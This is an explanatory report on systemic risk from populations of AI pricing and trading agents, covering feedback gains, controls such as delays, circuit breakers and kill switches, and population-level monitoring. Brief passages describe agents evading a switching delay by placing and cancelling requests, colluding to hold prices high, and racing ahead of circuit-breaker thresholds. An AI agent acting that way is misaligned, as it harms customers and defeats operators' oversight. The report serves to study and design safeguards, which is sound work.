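Suppose all four suppliers in the retail electricity market use pricing agents and retrain them on fresh sales data after each round of tariffs. The own effect is 0.2, so an agent that sets its yearly tariff $10 too high will set the next one $2 too high. The cross effect is 0.25, so each of its rivals will set its next tariff $2.50 too high. For simplicity, the effects are linear, so a mistake twice as large has twice the effect.

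Every row of the matrix then adds up to 0.2 + 3 × 0.25 = 0.95. When all the rows of a matrix like this have the same sum, that sum is the spectral radius. With a cross effect of 0.30, the spectral radius would be 1.10. The table follows a single $10 mistake by supplier A in both markets.

| Rounds after the mistake | A's error (cross effect 0.25) | Each rival's error (0.25) | A's error (cross effect 0.30) | Each rival's error (0.30) |
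| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $2.28 | $2.25 | $3.10 | $3.00 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $1.75 | $4.87 | $4.87 |
| 14 | $1.22 | $1.22 | $9.49 | $9.49 |
| 28 | $0.59 | $0.59 | $36.05 | $36.05 |

An error shared by all four suppliers halves in about 14 rounds in the first market and doubles in about seven in the second. By round two the suppliers' errors are almost equal, so anyone looking at the tariffs would probably blame a rise in wholesale costs. In a real market the growth would eventually stop, because customers would leave or a regulator would intervene, but the linear model can't predict when.

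No supplier would find the problem by testing its own agent. If the rivals' tariffs stay fixed, the gain is 0.2 in both markets and a mistake almost disappears within three rounds. The difference between the markets appears only as more agents adapt at once.

| Agents that adapt | Gain with cross effect 0.25 | Gain with cross effect 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
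| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Even a test with three adapting agents would suggest that both markets are comfortably stable.

The time an operator has to respond depends on the length of a round. With weekly updates and a gain of 1.10, a shared error grows by about half in a month, so the operator has time to call a meeting. With hourly updates, it grows nearly tenfold in a day. When the gain is 0.95, faster updates help, because a shared error halves in 14 hours instead of 14 weeks.

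However, a supplier's effects per round may change if it moves from weekly to hourly updates, so the suppliers would have to measure those effects again. Few households react to a new tariff within the hour, so each round's data would contain less of their reaction and more noise.

A spectral radius below one also doesn't rule out a large temporary swing. Suppose one supplier leads the market and ignores the others, and a small rival changes its tariff by $3 for each $1 change by the leader. If both own effects are 0.5, the spectral radius is only 0.5. But a $10 mistake by the leader makes the rival's tariff wrong by $30 for two rounds before the rival's error starts to shrink, which could put a small supplier out of business.

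### Measuring the effects in a real market

The most reliable way to estimate the effects is to change policies at random. In every round, the operator could ask each supplier to raise or lower its tariff by $5, depending on a coin toss, and record the tariff each agent wants to set next. If the coin tosses are independent, the operator can estimate all 16 effects from the same rounds.

How long the experiment takes depends on the noise. If, after allowing for wholesale costs, other influences move each agent's tariff by about $2 a round, 64 rounds are enough to estimate the gain to within about 0.10, which is just precise enough to tell 0.95 from 1.10. That is 15 months of weekly updates or less than three days of hourly ones. If other influences move the tariffs by $10 a round, it takes 1,600 rounds, or 31 years of weekly updates. Suppliers that update slowly would do better to use a simulated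 copy of the market, where they can repeat a round thousands of times, though the simulated households may not behave like real ones.

An event study uses changes that were going to happen anyway. A software fault might freeze one supplier's tariff for a day, or a supplier might install a new pricing model on a date fixed months earlier. The operator compares how the rivals' tariffs change from before the event to after it with how they move when nothing has happened. The cause of the event must be unrelated to the state of the market. An emergency price rise is a bad choice because whatever caused it probably affected the rivals too.

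The main danger in using ordinary logs is that a common shock can look like agents reacting to one another. If wholesale costs rise for two weeks running, all four tariffs rise twice, and a simple regression will show strong cross effects even if no agent reacted to another. Mahrous and Di Pietro make the same point about common shocks, and add that each entry in the matrix concerns what agent *i* would have learned if agent *j* had deployed a different policy, which nobody observes directly.

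Other errors are easier to avoid:

- An agent may react to a rival's price under a fixed policy, as the booksellers' programs did, and also change its policy when it retrains. Pausing retraining for some rounds separates the two reactions.
- Households may take several rounds to respond. A cross effect of 0.10 in each of the next three rounds puts the market on the same side of one as a single effect of 0.30, although errors grow more slowly. Counting only the first round would make the market look much safer than it is.
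- A $5 change won't trigger a rule that takes effect at $50.

When the gain is close to one, a small error in estimating the cross effect can leave an operator unsure whether its market is stable. For example, if the true cross effect could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.28, the gain could be from 0.86 to 1.04. The operator could also estimate a branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event sets off, which is better suited to continuous monitoring.

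Mahrous and Di Pietro say that testing whether a measured spectral radius predicts instability in practice is still future work. The theory is sound under its assumptions, but its value as a measuring tool is unproven.

Logs are enough to estimate whether agents' reactions settle or grow if the rest of the feedback loop is known. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had six language-model agents forecast a price over 50 rounds. In one kind of market, they added 3 to the average forecast, multiplied the sum by 20/21 and added a little noise to get the price, so it could settle at 60. They then fitted a rule to each agent's forecasts. The most important coefficient was the weight on the latest change in price, which measures how strongly the agent follows trends.

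An operator can use that rule to calculate the gain. If every agent takes the last price and adds a multiple of the latest price change, disturbances die out when the multiple is below 1.05 and grow into widening swings when it is above. People in the original experiment had an average multiple of 0.67. GPT-4 agents were close to that, and GPT-3.5 agents followed trends more strongly. Prices in some of the human groups still swung for all 50 rounds, so an average multiple below 1.05 does not prove that a market will be calm.

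### Agents that adapt without retraining

In the theory, an agent's policy changes when its developer retrains it. A language-model agent can also change its behaviour from hour to hour with the same parameters, because of what is in its context (the text it reads before acting).

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues showed every agent all the past prices but varied how many of its own earlier messages it could reread. GPT-4 agents that could reread three or more messages converged, but those that could reread only the last one did not, whether higher forecasts raised or lowered the price. A developer who shortens an agent's memory to save money could therefore make a market unstable without changing the model.

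In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 50 GPT-5 agents in a game with network effects, where taking part is worth more when more agents do so. An agent that takes part gains its private value, which ranges from 0 to 49 across agents, plus β for each other participant, minus a price. Before deciding, each agent predicted how many would take part. The researchers compared these predictions with the equilibrium, the number that would take part if every agent expected that number.

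The table gives the typical error in the number of participants.

| Prices over the rounds | β = 0.25, shortest history | β = 0.25, longest history | β = 0.75, shortest history | β = 0.75, longest history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Zigzag, narrowing | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Zigzag, widening | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

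With no history, the errors were 6.7 and 14.0. A short history was therefore often worse than none, and a long one helped most when prices had moved in one direction.

The agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. One explanation is that they underestimated how much they would influence one another. Because the private values are one unit apart, β more participants join for each extra one that everyone expects, so the gain is β. A $1 price cut therefore eventually adds 1/(1 − β) participants, which is 1.3 when β is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.75. An agent that considers only the direct effect of the price will underestimate the change by much more when β is 0.75.

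Both gains are below one, so simple agents that expected the last round's number to repeat would have reached the equilibrium if the price had stayed the same. But the researchers changed the price every round, so the experiment does not test the threshold. It is evidence against the assumption that an agent's reactions are fixed, since the same model given the same price made different predictions depending on the past prices it had seen. A reflexivity matrix measured after a steady month may therefore be inaccurate after a turbulent one.

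Whether agents' reactions settle or grow also depends on which other agents they deal with. In *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, in a market where raising the average forecast by 1 raised the price by about 0.95. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models tested produced a bubble every time, ten never did, and one did in 40% of runs. The researchers then mixed two models that always produced bubbles with four that never did, and bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs that differed only in their random seed. In 12% of runs, the bubble came after a fairly calm first half.

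The steady models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, changed their behaviour when each was placed among five copies of a bubble-prone model. Both began by forecasting 60, earned less than they could have, and started to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, and the bubbles took longer to form. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned two-thirds more than GPT-5 Mini had in the same position, and the bubbles formed slightly faster and burst sooner than they did without it. A test using only copies of Gemini would have shown no movement.

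This was only one mixture of models, and the original experiment was probably in Gemini's training data, because Gemini sometimes cited the market's pricing formula without being given it. Still, the results are a good reason to measure effects with the actual mix of agents and over long runs. They are also a reason to repeat the runs, since any single run of the mixed market had a roughly even chance of being calm.

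### Stable markets with bad outcomes

A market can pass every stability test and still serve its customers badly. For example, pricing agents sometimes hold prices at a high but stable level, and an operator that looked only at the gain would approve of those prices.

Stable markets can also magnify permanent changes. Suppose a new tax would lead each of the four electricity suppliers to raise its tariff by $1 if its agent did not react to past tariffs. With a gain of 0.95, the first $1 leads to another 95 cents, then 90 cents, and so on, until the tariffs settle $1/(1 − 0.95) = $20 higher. With a gain of 0.5, the tariffs households pay would rise by $2.

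Retraining can also preserve a mistake when agents stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. If household agents learn from a few early complaints that one supplier is unreliable, they stop choosing it. Without new customers, the supplier gets no new reviews, so retraining leaves the agents' opinion unchanged even if the supplier has improved. Sending a small random share of willing households to that supplier would produce the missing data.

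Making a market more stable may not improve its outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest penalising each agent for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which increases the curvature μ<sub>*i*</sub> and so lowers every entry in that agent's row. A penalty equal to a fifth of the original curvature would lower the electricity market's figure from 1.10 to 0.92. It would also pull the tariffs towards the reference, so a reference taken from a year of high prices would keep them high. The operator therefore has to check that the tariffs have stopped moving and also compare them with the suppliers' costs.

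## Choosing limits, delays and halts

An operator that has measured how similarly agents act and how they react to one another can choose among several controls. Each affects how similarly the agents act, the gain of their feedback loop, how fast they react or the combined size of their actions.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Who can impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on rate and exposure | Size | A deployer, or the operator as a condition of access |
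| Random delays | Speed, and the size of each day's total | The operator, or a deployer with many clients |
| Trading in batches | Speed | The operator |
| Circuit breakers | Speed and size | The operator, or a regulator across several markets |
| Varied exit rules | Likeness and gain | A deployer with many clients, or a regulator |
| Varied models | Likeness | Principals, through their choice of agent |

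Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them. The electricity market belongs in the middle tier because its operator can change the rules for switching supplier but can't rewrite the household agents.

### Caps on rate and exposure

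Since the flash crash of 2010, American regulators have required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker's system must reject any order that would take a client over its credit limit or that looks like a mistake in price or size. European rules that took effect in 2018 add a cap on the number of messages and a function that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. They also require a throttle, which switches off a trading program after a set number of repeated trades until a staff member restarts it.

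Caps cause little disruption in normal times because they rarely take effect, but they fail if nothing enforces them. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

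A cap on each participant also doesn't limit the total. If every household agent may switch once a month, all of them can still switch on the same day. Some caps make matters worse by forcing a sale, as the lenders' limits probably did in August 2007, so refusing the next purchase is safer than demanding that someone sell.

The electricity operator could instead cap the number of new customers each supplier accepts. Households turned away would miss the saving, and a supplier might advertise a very cheap tariff that only a few could get.

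### Random delays

When agents act for 600,000 households, one price cut can move 450,000 customers in a day. If the operator gives each switch a random date within the next 30 days, the cheapest supplier gains about 15,000 customers a day. A fixed delay of two weeks would not help, because all 450,000 would still arrive together.

Customers lose part of their saving while they wait. The table assumes that the new tariff saves each household $120 a year, or about 33 cents a day, and that the first switches happen at once.

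| Switches spread over | New customers a day | Average wait | Average loss per household | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 450,000 | None | $0 | $0 |
| 10 days | 45,000 | 4.5 days | $1.48 | $0.7 million |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 14.5 days | $4.77 | $2.1 million |
| 90 days | 5,000 | 44.5 days | $14.63 | $6.6 million |

Over 30 days, households lose between $0 and $9.53 each, depending on their luck in the random draw. The draw gives every household the same chance, whereas a queue would favor the fastest agents.

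The delay costs $2.1 million, but it could save more than that. Suppose the supplier has bought electricity for 50,000 more homes and would have to pay an extra $10 a home, or $4 million in all, to supply the other 400,000 at short notice. With the delay, the first unplanned customers arrive on the fourth day. If three days' notice is enough to buy electricity at normal prices, the delay saves the $4 million.

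The delay also works better if agents check the tariff again before the switch takes effect. The supplier could then raise its tariff on the fourth day, and most of the remaining 400,000 households might stay with their current suppliers. Without that second check, all 450,000 would still switch by the end of the month.

Spreading the switches also changes the gain. Suppose a random fraction *f* of agents acts in each round and the rest stay as they are. If the gain is *g* when all of them act at once, it becomes

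1 − *f*(1 − *g*).

| What agents do | Gain if all act at once | Half act each round | One in 30 acts each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overshoot | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.92 |
| Settle | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Follow one another | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.003 |

Agents overshoot if they rush to the cheapest supplier, force its tariff up and then rush away in greater numbers. Spreading their switches over time makes these swings shrink instead of grow. If agents follow one another in the same direction, spreading the switches only slows the growth of a disturbance, which then doubles in about 208 rounds instead of seven. This gives the operator more time to intervene, but stopping the growth requires another measure. Spreading the switches also makes a market that was already settling take longer to settle.

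Agents could evade the delay by requesting switches to every supplier every day and cancelling the ones they didn't want. The operator could prevent this by allowing only one pending switch per electricity meter.

### Trading in batches

Most share markets match orders continuously and, at any given price, fill the earliest order first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that this makes tiny advantages in speed too valuable. They studied the E-mini future and a fund that tracks the same index. When one price moved, the other was briefly out of date, and the fastest firm could profit from the difference. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated the total profit from this pair of products at about $75 million a year.

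Their remedy is to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. Firms that react within the same interval have to compete on price. Firms that post standing offers usually have time to correct them when news arrives, so they can offer better prices. Everyone has to wait briefly, though, and traders may move to a rival market that still matches orders continuously.

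Batches stop races but not herding, because the single price will still be low if nearly everyone wants to sell. Weekly batches alone would make the electricity market worse, since all 450,000 households would switch at the same moment. Batches could help if suppliers also stated how many homes they could serve at each tariff. The operator would then fill the 50,000 places at the cheapest supplier by lottery and offer the other households the next-best tariff. Households would wait up to a week, and the operator would have to check that four suppliers bidding together every week did not learn to keep their prices high.

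### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. After 2010, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% away from their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, stops it again at 13%, and ends it for the day at 20%.

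The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and prices never fell far enough to reach the second threshold. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and with some prices frozen, arbitrageurs found it hard to tell what a fund was worth and were less willing to correct its price.

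China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of opening and the second within about two minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which investors sell early because they fear that a halt will trap them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if every investor is rational. But investors were also worried about a weaker currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker was probably only part of the cause.

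The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for trading to calm down after the first halt. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

AI agents could produce a stronger magnet effect than people do, because they can read the rule and continuously track the distance to the threshold. Suppose the electricity operator suspends switching once 100,000 households have switched in a day. An agent that sees the count reach 90,000 has reason to switch at once, even if it would otherwise have waited.

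Slowing switches in steps gives agents less to gain from switching early. If the operator spread any switches after the first 50,000 over 10 days, switching before that threshold would save an agent's household only $1.48 on average. A full halt could also trap customers with a failing supplier, so the operator would need to exempt those customers.

### A model of AI wealth advisers

Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026) compares several of these measures in one simulated market, where AI agents advise private investors and trade for them. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares every day and adjusts its client's portfolio to match when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents hold fewer shares when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after the portfolio has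 fallen 15% from its peak. The agents' combined trades move prices, and the new prices feed into the next risk check.

The underlying returns cover 8,312 trading days for 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli divided the agents among five model providers by their share of chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. The share of the models' views common to all providers, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in views is specific to the client. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market and their portfolios turn over at about 100% a year, compared with 75% for ordinary households.

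The measure of harm is the five-day fall in the whole market caused by the agents, at the level exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month. The market's annual volatility barely changed, at 19.5% with no agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the problem.

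### Why shared views caused crowding more than market-wide selling

The agents' views were only about as varied as those of two independent investors, but changing how similar the views were had little effect on market-wide falls. An agent that prefers one share usually sells others to buy it, so when many agents have the same preference, they crowd into the same shares without selling much of the market as a whole. Kohli tested this by letting agents act more strongly on their views. Price distortions between shares rose from 3.3% to 4.5%, while the market-wide measure barely changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, and the risk checks made them do so.

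Crowding can even reduce the price fall from a market-wide sale in this model, because the price effect of an imbalance grows with its square root. Suppose agents' views have created an excess of 100 buy orders in share A and 100 sell orders in share B, which moves A up by √100 = 10 and B down by 10. Risk checks then trigger 19 sell orders in each share. The effect on A drops to √81 = 9 and the effect on B becomes −√119 ≈ −10.9, so the average price falls by about 0.95. Without the crowding, both shares would fall by √19, or about 4.4.

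This cushioning mostly disappeared when Kohli made price effects proportional to the size of the imbalance, so real markets may not have it. The argument that risk checks cause the market-wide selling does not depend on the cushioning.

### Which measures reduced the losses

The next table shows how each measure changed the market-wide falls and the clients' annual returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs.

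| Measure | Change in market-wide falls | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personal advice | +6% | +0.41 |
| Random noise in agents' views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Risk rules varied between agents | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' combined trades in busy periods | −35% | 0.00 |
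| Spread trades, varied rules and the cap together | −63% | +0.36 |

The cap took effect on 14.6% of days when Kohli used it alone, but on only 0.7% in the combination. A tighter cap reduced the falls by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. Under 14 other sets of assumptions, the combination still reduced the falls by 59–70%. The benefit to clients did not persist in those runs, where the effect ranged from −1.03 to +2.73 percentage points and was never clearly different from zero.

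The best measure depended on the agents' exit rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their rules reduced the falls by 65%, while spreading trades over time reduced them by 19%. When they all sold after a set loss, spreading trades reduced the falls by 34% and varying the rules reduced them by only 8%, which could be chance. Spreading trades helped less in the first case because every agent still saw the same rise in volatility. Sales after a loss are large and sudden, so spreading them makes one sale less likely to set off the next.

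Kohli also gives a formula for the gain when price effects are proportional to sales. It multiplies four numbers: the agents' share of the market, the fraction of them with the exit rule, how much they sell in response to a given price fall, and how far each sale lowers the price. Halving any of these halves the gain, and halving the gain from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the total fall from five times the initial fall to about 1.7 times. An exposure limit and a change of exit rule can therefore have the same effect on a chain of sales.

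In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. Combining the measures cut this addition to 2.5 points. In a replay of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they had sold early and were buying again before the market reached it.

The ranking of the measures is more credible than the percentages. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also has no other investors who learn to anticipate the agents' sales. The results depend, too, on how many buyers remain. In a variation where buyers withdrew sharply in turbulent periods, one of three markets collapsed without the measures and none did with them.

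The same approach would suit household agents that leave any supplier whose credit rating falls below a certain grade. Deployers could set different grades for different households or spread the departures over several weeks. The households that left a weakening supplier last would bear the cost.

### When more models help

Using more models, the usual advice for making agents less alike, has limited effect because models from different developers share many of their errors. In Kohli's model, even an equal split among unlimited providers raises the effective number of investors only from 2.0 to 3.5. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that a shared model leaves a minimum level of risk, which falls only if someone prevents the failure or removes the common exposure. The simulation suggests that changing the automatic rules around the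 models would be an easier remedy for market-wide selling than changing the models themselves.

Using more models does reduce the damage when one provider fails. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40% and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When all the providers received the false information, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3%, whether there were ten equal providers or one dominant one. The fake headline that made models from three developers sell everything was also a shock that affected all the providers at once.

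### What supervisors propose

The Bank of England's public position changed within a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets and that its job was to monitor developments (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected the charge. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations of herding.

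Breeden's June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, raised the possibility of market-wide controls. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for research and other low-risk tasks, but Breeden warned that this could change quickly and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden proposed exploring whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to study which features of agents cause herding. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

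Changing agents' goals would affect the gain. An agent that counted the harm done by its own sales would sell less in a falling market, but its principal would bear the cost, so few principals would choose such an agent. A kill switch affects size and speed, but it could backfire if agents were also the main buyers, because switching them all off would remove the demand holding the price up.

By September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents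 gained more authority (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

### What insurers say about losses that arrive together

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through its AI agent. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total typically varies by about $3 million. If all the agents use the same model and fail together, the expected total is still $10 million a year, but about once a century the insurer owes $1 billion.

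Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They say that most of the risk from agents is hidden in ordinary cyber and liability policies, whose premiums do not reflect it. They advise insurers to track their total exposure to these models and to require regular tests. For the largest losses, they suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for model developers and government backstops. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would gain if the market grew, but it is still true that a failure at one provider could cause losses across many deployments at once.

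Insurers could require limits and varied exit rules as a condition of cover before any regulator acted. However, Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure for as long as those losses remain uninsurable. This exclusion would leave deployers to bear the losses and give insurers less reason to help prevent them.

### The case against early rules

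Few financial firms have given agents much freedom. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions and 46% let agents act within set restrictions. Only 22% allowed conditional autonomy and 2% broad autonomy, as Business Quarter reported. Traders expect agentic trading to remain a long way off, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). Rules written now would have to rely on simulations and on the record of much simpler programs. They might also keep out agents that would have steadied prices, as arbitrage programs did in the currency market.

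A common rule can also make agents act alike. If a regulator required every agent to reduce its holdings after the same loss, the agents would all sell together. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand showed in 2004 that uniform risk limits can make prices more volatile. China's regulator also had to withdraw a circuit breaker within a week of introducing it to calm the market.

These are good reasons not to fix thresholds early, but weaker reasons not to prepare. An operator can't build a system for queuing switches during a rush. The electricity operator could build one while agents act for only 10% of households, set the delay to zero, and lengthen it only when a price cut starts to move more customers than suppliers can serve.

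## Monitoring a population of agents after deployment

An operator can lengthen a delay at the right time only if it can see the whole market, but a company that deploys agents sees only its own part. Suppose 600,000 households use agents, and 30 companies each run the agents for 20,000 of them. One supplier cuts its price, and within a day each company logs 15,000 households moving to a cheaper tariff. Every switch is correct and no log contains an error. The problem becomes visible only when somebody combines the 30 logs and finds 450,000 switches in one day.

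Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call this the population-scale monitoring gap. The institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned Reid and colleagues' study and released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

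### Who can see the population and who can act

The three tiers of governance differ in who could close the gap.

| | One organisation | A shared agreement | Open environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the records | The organisation | Each participant holds its own | Each deployer holds its own, and many agents have no verifiable identity |
| Who can measure the whole | The organisation | The operator, if participants must share data | Nobody by default |
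| Who can intervene | The organisation can stop any agent | The operator can pause activity | Each deployer can restrict only its own agents |

An organisation that runs every agent has all the data, but its staff may not keep up with the agents. Reid and colleagues advise it to track how long actions wait for approval, how often reviewers overrule an agent and how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

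When several organisations share an agreement, it has to require them to share data. Collusion is profitable for the agents' principals and hard to see, so companies whose agents collude would have the least reason to share data voluntarily. With this data, the operator can look for prices that change together or customers who all move at once.

In open environments, participants don't interact through a platform, so nobody is in a position to collect the data. Volunteers could combine what their own agents see and estimate the rest, but Reid and colleagues say these methods are at an early stage. Meanwhile, a deployer can limit how much its agent spends and how fast it acts, and refuse to deal with counterparts it can't verify.

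A company leaves the first tier without choosing to when its customers start sending agents, although Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. This is one reason to keep measuring the share of counterparts that are agents.

### Six measurements for the electricity market

The operator of the electricity market could monitor six quantities. The thresholds below assume that each supplier can take on 100,000 extra homes at short notice.

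| Quantity | Data needed and who holds them | Interval | Threshold | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-to-agent share | Quotes and switches, with both sides labelled; operator and suppliers | Monthly | Agents act for 13% of households | Turn on the random delay |
| Residual correlation | 1,000 agents' answers to imaginary offers; operator, with developers' help | Quarterly, and after major model releases | A rise of 0.05 | Lengthen the delay and look for a shared cause |
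| Estimated gain | Tariffs before and after small random changes; operator and suppliers | Every 64 rounds of tariffs | 0.8 | Pause retraining at one supplier |
| Speed of response | Times of price changes and switch requests; operator | Daily | Half of switches arrive within three days of a price cut | Turn on the random delay |
| Concentration | Model provider and meter number for each agent; developers | Monthly | One provider or principal acts for 100,000 households | Stagger that provider's updates and require a backup |
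| Drift from the human-era baseline | Switching records from before agents arrived; suppliers | Weekly | Outside the range of 99% of baseline weeks | Repeat the tests against other agents |

The 13% comes from the worst case, in which every agent follows the same rule. A supplier's three rivals have 750,000 customers between them, and 100,000 is 13% of that. A gain of 0.8 turns a lasting $1 shock into a $5 one, and still leaves room for an error of 0.1 in the estimate. A supplier needs three days' notice to buy electricity at normal prices.

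The operator should use the level of residual correlation to decide how long the delay must be, and treat a rise in that level as the warning. An alarm set at an absolute limit would be little use, because language models are already so alike that it would sound constantly from the first day.

The baseline has to be saved early, because households that still choose for themselves will become fewer and less typical, and the tariffs they see will increasingly reflect what agents do. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent with its own past behaviour. A supplier could replay the same 500 recorded conversations to its sales agent every month and check whether the replies change, which would show that the agent has changed. If profits fall while the replies stay the same, the cause is probably in the market.

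Kohli used 240 simulated markets with AI wealth advisers to test which measurements from a market's first two and a half years predicted the worst falls that agents caused in the next two and a half. The day-to-day variation in agents' combined trading explained 35% of the differences between markets, the agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the correlation of their views explained 12%. The concentration of model providers explained none of them, though it does determine how much damage one provider's failure can do.

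An index that adjusted the variation in agents' trading for market volatility and for the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. Adding the estimated gain did not improve the index, because the gain was low in nearly all these markets. The index had an advantage because Kohli derived its formula from the same model that produced the data. Still, the best predictors all required data on the agents' combined trading, which no single deployer can see.

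### The branching ratio

The gain of the tariff loop describes what happens from one round to the next. Trades and switches can happen at any moment, so the branching ratio *n*, the average number of events that each event directly sets off, suits them better. An outside event leads to an average of *n* reactions, then *n*² reactions to those, and so on, for a total of *n*/(1 − *n*) when *n* is below 1. At *n* = 0.8, each outside event leads to an average of four others, so 80% of all events are reactions.

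Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the ratio for the E-mini future with a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where μ is the rate of outside events and φ is the extra activity that remains from each earlier event, at time *t*<sub>*i*</sub>. The branching ratio is the total area under φ. Their events were changes in the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, and they fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes.

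The ratio, a measure of how much a market reacts to itself, rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. The researchers attributed the rise to automated trading. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the ratio reached 0.95, and it was already unusually high at about 2:30 p.m., before the price collapsed. On 27 April 2010, after a cut to Greece's credit rating, prices and volume moved on a similar scale but the ratio stayed normal. The ratio therefore seemed to distinguish a market reacting to itself from one reacting to news.

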